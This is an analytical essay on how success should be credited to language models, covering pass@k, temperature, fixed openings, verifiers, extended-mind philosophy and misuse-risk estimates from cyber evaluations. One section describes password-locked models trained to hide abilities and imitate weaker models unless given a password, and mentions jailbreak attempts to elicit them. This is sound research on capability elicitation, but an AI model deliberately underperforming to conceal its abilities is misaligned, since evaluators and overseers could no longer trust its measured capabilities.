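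Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by fixing the first two tokens of every answer. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, these were a period with a blank line, followed by "Okay". This raised MATH-500 pass@1 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised it from 72 to 87 percent. The trained versions of both models were already several times more likely than the base models to use these openings.

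Wang and colleagues chose an opening without using an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the base model was likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed most. For Olmo, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings.

It makes sense to count such an opening as part of the sampler. It is the same for every problem, so it contains nothing about any particular solution, and choosing one of 20 openings adds at most 4.3 bits of information for an entire benchmark. The weights still have to supply the reasoning. An opening written separately for each problem would be different, because it could contain a hint or even the answer. "Alright" is a borderline case in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, since they took it from a model trained against a verifier, but one common word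 can carry very little of what that model learned.

Another experiment shows why the openings work. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training data and retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. The word has no mathematical content, but it preceded step-by-step reasoning in the edited training text, so supplying it made the model continue with that kind of text.

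An opening doesn't always recover the full gain from training. Wang and colleagues matched the trained versions of their models on several benchmarks, while Zhang and colleagues recovered about a third of the gain on AIME and needed later tokens for most of the rest. Differences in the models, training and problem difficulty could all contribute. Wang and colleagues also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

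### How temperature changes pass@k

Pass@k also depends on the temperature, and changing it can make pass@k curves cross without any training. Suppose success on each of four problems depends on one token. On three of them, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. On the fourth, it gives the right token 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
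|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | about 100% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 75% |

Lowering the temperature makes the three easier problems more reliable and the hard one almost impossible. The curves cross as those of base and trained models do, even though every row uses the same weights. A crossing alone therefore doesn't show that a model has lost an ability, because a change in how strongly the sampler favors likely tokens would produce the same pattern.

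Real answers involve thousands of choices, so a very high temperature also introduces mistakes in steps the model would otherwise get right. The best temperature is usually in between and rises with k. For a small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Mild sharpening can help even at large k. When Talwar and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model toward the power distribution, its pass@k on MATH500 at large k improved with α = 1.5 but fell with stronger sharpening.

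Researchers usually compare base and trained models at the same temperature, but this doesn't make the models' answers equally varied. At temperature 0.6, Zhang and colleagues' base model averaged 15.6 different openings in 16 AIME answers, and the trained model averaged 3.2. Raising the trained model's temperature didn't improve its pass@256, which was highest at 0.6 among the three settings they tried (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). So RLVR's effect wasn't simply a lower temperature that a user could raise again.

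### Training without a correctness signal

A related test withholds the correct answers during training instead of during sampling. If a model improves when its rewards contain no information about correctness, it can't have learned from them which answers are right.

In the simplest case, a reward for confidence can build power sampling into the weights. Suppose training gives each answer x a reward r(x) and penalizes the model, with strength β, for drifting from the base probabilities p. The optimal model gives x a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Setting r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x) turns this into p(x)^α, the power distribution.

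Talwar and colleagues trained three models this way, and the results depended heavily on the model. They compared the results with low-temperature sampling, which requires no training.

| Model | Benchmark | Low temperature | Trained on its own log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 41.7% | 43.6% |
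| | GPQA-Diamond | 29.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Both | 63.1% and 31.4% | Collapsed into short answers |

Instruction tuning may have protected the first two models by teaching them how long an answer should be. The base model, which is the kind of model the dispute is about, had no such protection.

Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and others in which even randomly assigned rewards improved the reasoning of some models. The proposed explanation is that training strengthens habits the model already had from pretraining, which fits the finding that a fixed opening can recover much of the gain from RLVR. If so, the effect should depend on a model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier reports that reinforcement learning produced limited gains in Llama models, and larger ones after further pretraining on mathematics. Researchers who test only one model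 family can therefore mistake a habit of that family for a general effect of RLVR. Training a second copy of each model on random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the verifier.

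## Where to draw the boundary of the system

Anyone who credits a success to a model has to decide which parts of the system "the model" includes. This choice sets the system boundary. The table lists five boundaries, from narrowest to widest.

| Boundary | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Fixed sampler | The weights and one sampler with fixed settings |
| Any verifier-free sampler | The weights and whichever sampler works best without a verifier |
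| Self-checking | The weights, which both write the answers and judge them |
| Usable verifier | The weights and a verifier that people would have in actual use |
| Oracle verifier | The weights and a verifier that is always right, even if only an evaluator could have it |

### One problem under five boundaries

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, and a system can sample up to 500 answers from it.

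With a fixed sampler, the model gives one answer, which is correct 0.2 percent of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 raises this to 41 percent if each correct answer is seven times as probable as each wrong one, but lowers it to 0.03 percent if each correct answer is half as probable as each wrong one.

A model can check its own answers, with a program returning the first one it accepts. Suppose about 0.2 percent of the model's answers are correct. If it accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and 1 percent of its wrong ones, the program would return a correct answer 15 percent of the time. If it accepts 80 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, the program would do so only 0.5 percent of the time.

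Suppose a model has a 0.2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a user samples 500 independent answers. A user with an exact verifier, such as a proof checker, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.998^500, or 63 percent. A user who has no verifier and picks one of the answers at random succeeds with probability 0.2 percent. An evaluator who has the answer key and counts any correct answer as a success reports 63 percent in either case.

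| Boundary | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampler | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Any verifier-free sampler | 41% | 0.03% |
| Self-checking | 15% | 0.5% |
| Usable verifier | 63% | 0.2% |
| Oracle verifier | 63% | 63% |

The three middle boundaries depend on facts about the model or the user that can't be inferred from p. The oracle score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how anyone would find the correct answer.

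### Testing the boundaries

A boundary is too generous if a random generator would score well under it. Suppose the answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and the generator guesses uniformly. With a fixed sampler, it is right 0.1 percent of the time, and checking its own answers doesn't help because its verdicts are random too. With an exact verifier and 500 attempts, it succeeds 39 percent of the time, so the model's 63 percent with the same setup is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. If the answer were a long program, 63 percent would be much stronger evidence, because random guessing would almost never succeed.

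Allowing any verifier-free sampler leaves a loophole. Samplers use pseudorandom numbers, which depend on a starting number called the seed. If someone tries 500 seeds with the random generator, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one produces the right answer on the first attempt. Counting that seed as part of the sampler would credit the generator with solving the problem, even though someone needed the answer to choose the seed. Evaluators should therefore use the same sampler for every problem or choose it without using the answers.

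That rule is one case of a more general test, which an added part passes if it carries no information about the particular answer. A proof checker passes because its rules are general, while an answer key and a knowledgeable judge fail. Self-checking also passes if the checking prompt contains nothing about the problem.

Another way to locate the boundary is to change the verifier. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of a model's programs are correct and another 8 are wrong but pass weak tests. With 500 attempts, the model scores 99 percent on the weak tests and 63 percent on tests that catch every mistake. The 36-point difference depends on the weak tests, so it doesn't reflect the model's ability. An oracle score should hold up with another accurate verifier, but it may drop a lot with a verifier that users have.

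None of these boundaries is very informative without a stated budget. With an exact verifier, the same model succeeds 18 percent of the time when given 100 attempts and 86 percent when given 1,000. The number of attempts doesn't fully specify the budget, because attempts vary in length. Yue and colleagues limited each answer to 16,384 tokens, so 500 answers could take 8.2 million tokens, and self-checking would take more.

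The sampler also matters at large k. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. It compared this flexible order with left-to-right generation on the HumanEval programming problems, using the same weights and 1,024 samples per problem. For 21.3 percent of the problems, only left-to-right generation found a solution, and for 0.6 percent, only flexible order did. The paper found that flexible order tends to postpone uncertain words such as "Therefore" until the surrounding text has settled what they must be, so the model explores fewer lines of reasoning. A pass@k score therefore describes the weights together with a particular sampler.

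### The case for the widest boundary

Yue and colleagues chose the oracle boundary to find the limit of what a model can do. This is a reasonable way to look for lost or gained solutions, as long as lucky answers don't help one model more than another.

Yue and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't require an answer key. They calculated the base model's perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens) on solutions that the trained model had written, and concluded that the base model could already produce such reasoning.

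But an average can hide a crucial step that is very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.95. If the probability of one crucial token falls to 0.0001, the average (a geometric mean) drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, but the solution becomes 9,500 times rarer. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of a solution high probability, but not that it would find the crucial step in 1,000 attempts.

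Yue and colleagues also use the base model's oracle score as a target for training. Their "sampling efficiency gap" is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. In the run where GRPO raised pass@1 to 28.3 percent, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1 percent, so the gap was 40.8 points. They conclude from such gaps that current algorithms are far from optimal. But the gap compares an oracle score with a fixed-sampler score, so some of the 40.8 points may come from lucky guesses that better reasoning would never reproduce.

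### Crediting the model together with its verifier

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary around the model and a verifier. The language model generates a plan, and a set of programs called critics check it. A controller turns the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the loop continues until the plan passes every critic that checks correctness.

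When a language model proposes plans and critics check them, credit can be divided by what each part contributes. The critics make the system sound, meaning that any plan it returns is correct. How close the system comes to being complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, depends on whether the model can suggest the right candidates. This division is more informative than a Shapley split, which would give each part a number of points without identifying its contribution.

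Their results illustrate the division. In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the critic was VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the task. With VAL's feedback, the success rate reached 82 percent within 15 rounds. When the names of the objects and actions were disguised, the rate reached only about 10 percent. VAL was just as exact in both versions, and renaming doesn't affect conventional planning software. The drop must therefore come from the model, which produced far fewer workable plans when the words were unfamiliar.

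The critics can do more than accept or reject a plan, so the 82 percent isn't a pass@15 score. They can point out one error, list all the errors, or propose part of a plan. A bare rejection only helps to select an answer, but a list of errors gives the model information about this particular plan, and a proposed step may be part of the solution. Anyone who reports a success "with a verifier" should therefore say what the verifier sent back to the model.

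Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this loop partly because a person who knows the answer can steer a model toward it by prompting again whenever it goes wrong. They compare this to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.

The claim that language models can't check their own plans is outdated. It rests on results from models such as GPT-4, which did worse at coloring graphs when it criticized its own answers, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and moved on to wrong ones. Later models are much better verifiers, so they can now check their own work on some tasks that needed an outside critic in 2024.

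Another objection is that software exact enough to check a plan can sometimes find one. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient. Their proposal makes more sense for tasks that no planner fully covers. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier methods solved 0.7 percent of the problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and adding critics raised performance to about six times the baselines.

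### Parts of a model and parts of a system

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people and their tools. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) hold that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside the head. They discuss players of the video game Tetris, who often rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it fits. This takes about 300 milliseconds, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. They conclude that part of the credit for the result belongs to the tool.

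They don't extend this to every tool. An outside resource has to be reliably available when someone needs it, as a calculator is for a person who always carries one. A proof checker that runs after every attempt meets this condition, but an answer key doesn't, because it covers only the benchmark's problems. So even a theory that readily counts outside resources as part of the system supports the usable verifier boundary and not the oracle one.

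Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that connecting two things doesn't make one part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, but it isn't part of the muscle. Similarly, a proof checker doesn't become part of a language model when a program connects them. Adams and Aizawa also propose that thinking requires states whose meaning doesn't come from human convention. This criterion is less helpful here, because it's unclear whether a language model has such states either.

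The positions can be reconciled. Adams and Maher point out in *Cognitive Spread* that two connected things can form a third without either becoming part of the other. A model and a proof checker can therefore make up a system that reliably proves theorems, even if the model alone does not. The success rate should then be credited to the system, not the model. Adams and Maher also distinguish components by their exchanges, which are much richer within a component than between components. A verifier that returns only "accept" or "reject" passes one bit per answer, so by this standard it is clearly separate from the model.

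John Greco argues in *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009) that knowledge is a kind of success through ability, and that one purpose of the concept of knowledge is to identify good sources of information. A model that is right once in 500 attempts is a bad source for someone who asks it once, but the same model with a proof checker can be a good one. Wherever we draw the boundary, an answer that is right only because errors cancel doesn't count as knowledge on Greco's account.

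In *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), Wayne Riggs distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attribution. This helps with the remaining case, a valid proof that the model writes very rarely. We can attribute the proof to the model, which wrote every step, without praising the model as a good mathematician.

### An ability known to be in the weights

Usually nobody knows for certain what a model's weights can do, so it is hard to tell whether a boundary is in the right place. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose abilities were known. They trained a capable model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the model looks weak even though the ability is in its weights.

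They distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. The password is clearly a reasonable prompt, since it contains no information about how to solve any problem.

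An evaluator who uses a fixed sampler and no password would wrongly conclude that the locked model lacks the ability. Counting the password as part of the sampler, as with a fixed opening word, corrects this error, but the oracle boundary may not. In one version, the locked model imitated a generator that draws tokens from a fixed random distribution. Without the password, its correct answers should be about as rare as in random typing, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly contain none. The widest boundary therefore doesn't always credit a model with the most abilities, because pass@k can miss one that the right prompt would reveal at once.

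In practice, an evaluator may not find the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues tried worked examples, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password, and only prompts very close to the real password helped. Further training was much more effective. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example is strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

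Reinforcement learning with only a correctness signal also recovered most of the hidden programming ability if the locked model was imitating a good enough weak model. When the model was imitating the random generator, reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability, even though it was still in the weights, because the model produced no correct answers to reward.

These models may be easier to unlock than ordinary ones because Greenblatt and colleagues trained them directly on the strong behavior, whereas a base model picks up its abilities from scattered text. In a small artificial task, models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock.

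### When the prompt contains part of the solution

A prompt can also do much more than a password. In 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that several standard problems, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, can be solved faster than researchers had conjectured. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist who helped write an exposition of the proof, then tested how close public models were to finding it.

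She gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 a set of old notes by her student Shyan Akmal, which described an approach the two had tried without success. She attached a 1982 paper by Coppersmith and the paper stating a related set of conjectures. The prompt asked the models to refute the conjectures by applying the approach in the notes to one of two mathematical objects in Coppersmith's paper. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. After one more prompt, each model had an algorithm from which the main result follows by known arguments.

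Without the notes, each model failed all three of its runs, although the prompt still pointed to Coppersmith's paper. If the notes made no difference and the two models were equally capable, the chance that both successes would fall in the two runs with notes is 1 in 28. So the notes probably mattered, and Akmal and Vassilevska Williams deserve part of the credit for the successes. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the notes are more like a dictionary than a password.

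Six failed runs are too few to rule out a small chance of success. If each run had a 0.002 chance of success, all six would fail 99 percent of the time. So the models may have been able to find the proof without the notes in a few hundred attempts, in which case they would get full credit for it under the oracle boundary.

Vassilevska Williams argues that the prompts contained nothing she and Akmal hadn't known for years, so they had been about an hour of computing away from the result. That is probably a little too optimistic, because she chose Coppersmith's paper after seeing that it worked. Picking it from 1,000 candidate papers would take 10 bits of information, slightly more than picking the right answer from 500 samples. Without that hindsight, a researcher could still have tried all 1,000 papers, at 20 to 30 minutes each, and checked any proofs that came out, though the search would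 have been expensive.

### Verifiers and hints used only in training

In the cases so far, the verifier or the notes were present when the model produced its answer. RLVR uses a verifier during training and then removes it.

Clark and Chalmers separate outside factors that are active now from those that belong only to a system's history. Removing an active part lowers performance, but removing the training verifier changes nothing, because the trained model no longer uses it. Adams and Aizawa agree, noting that nobody would have mental images of cars if no one had invented the car, but that this historical fact doesn't make cars part of the images. So both sides would leave the training verifier outside the system that has the ability. It still deserves credit for causing the ability, as a teacher does.

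The same reasoning applies to hints. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* describes POPE, a training method for problems that a model never solves. POPE adds the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, which lets the model reach the answer and earn a reward. After training on a mixture of prompts with and without these hints, the model solves some of the hard problems without a hint. Those successes belong to the model, whereas a success with a hint before training belongs partly to whoever wrote the solution.

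A training verifier's mistakes can still affect a model after the verifier is removed, because a model rewarded for passing weak tests may keep writing programs that pass only weak tests.

### Forecasting what training can reinforce

The oracle boundary is the right one for predicting the effect of RLVR, because the training program has the answers. Ni and colleagues use pass@k to make this prediction. Left-to-right generation gave higher pass@k at large k, so they also used it during reinforcement learning. This simple method reached 89.1 percent on the GSM8K word problems and compared well with more complicated methods designed for diffusion models.

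The number of attempts in pass@k should match the number of samples the training run draws for a problem. If each sample has a 0.2 percent chance of being correct, a group of eight has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct answer. If the run visits the problem 20 times, it draws 160 samples, and the chance of at least one reward is 27 percent. Pass@1,024 would be 87 percent, which greatly overstates how likely this run is to learn from the problem.

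Even a well-matched forecast is rough, because p changes during training. Practice on easier problems can make the model more or less likely to solve a hard one. In a typical run from the POPE paper, the share of problems that the model failed in all 16 attempts first fell and then rose. The proposed explanation is that the model uses the same weights for all problems, so updates that favor the easier ones can undo progress on the harder ones.

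Some training methods can work even when a model's pass@k is low. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, then gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems before further reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The base model's pass@k is therefore a forecast only for training that relies on the model's own successes.

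### Predicting a product's reliability

For a product, the boundary should include exactly the verifier, sampler and budget that customers will get. If the product has no verifier, customers get the fixed-sampler success rate, however high pass@k is. Adding a person to check the answers helps only if that person can judge them, a point Kambhampati makes in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024).

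Users also tend to need several successes in a row. With an exact verifier and 500 attempts, the model in the example solves 63 percent of problems like this one, so it would complete ten in a row only 1 percent of the time. A system that solves 95 percent of them would complete all ten 60 percent of the time. A large-k benchmark score can't show that a product is this reliable unless customers can run as many attempts and have an equally good verifier.

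### Assessing misuse

The risk of misuse depends partly on whether a malicious user could recognize a success. If success is obvious and failures have no consequences, a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts may be nearly as dangerous as one that succeeds every time. If the user can't distinguish a working result from a plausible failure, the single-attempt success rate is a better guide to the risk.

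Failures often do have a cost. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the user, who then has to stop. With p = 0.002, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05) = 3.9 percent

With unlimited free attempts, it would approach 100 percent.

Evaluators sometimes report results under more than one boundary. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation, reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On another set, it reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The average describes what one attempt is likely to achieve, while the count of challenges solved at least once describes what someone could achieve if they can retry and recognize success. Both are useful, but the count is hard to interpret without the number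 of attempts.

The boundary matters much less when a model succeeds consistently, as results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, so the number of retries would still make a large difference.

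In December, AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

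Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, but not with a rate of one in 500. Nobody had to search through hundreds of failed runs to find a success, so a verifier deserves no credit for selecting one. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive, because even 12 straight failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, which would matter to an attacker who could retry.

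AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its tests don't show what a member of the public could do with the deployed products. The safeguards should count as part of the system in an assessment of misuse through a public product, but not in an assessment of what could happen if someone stole the weights.
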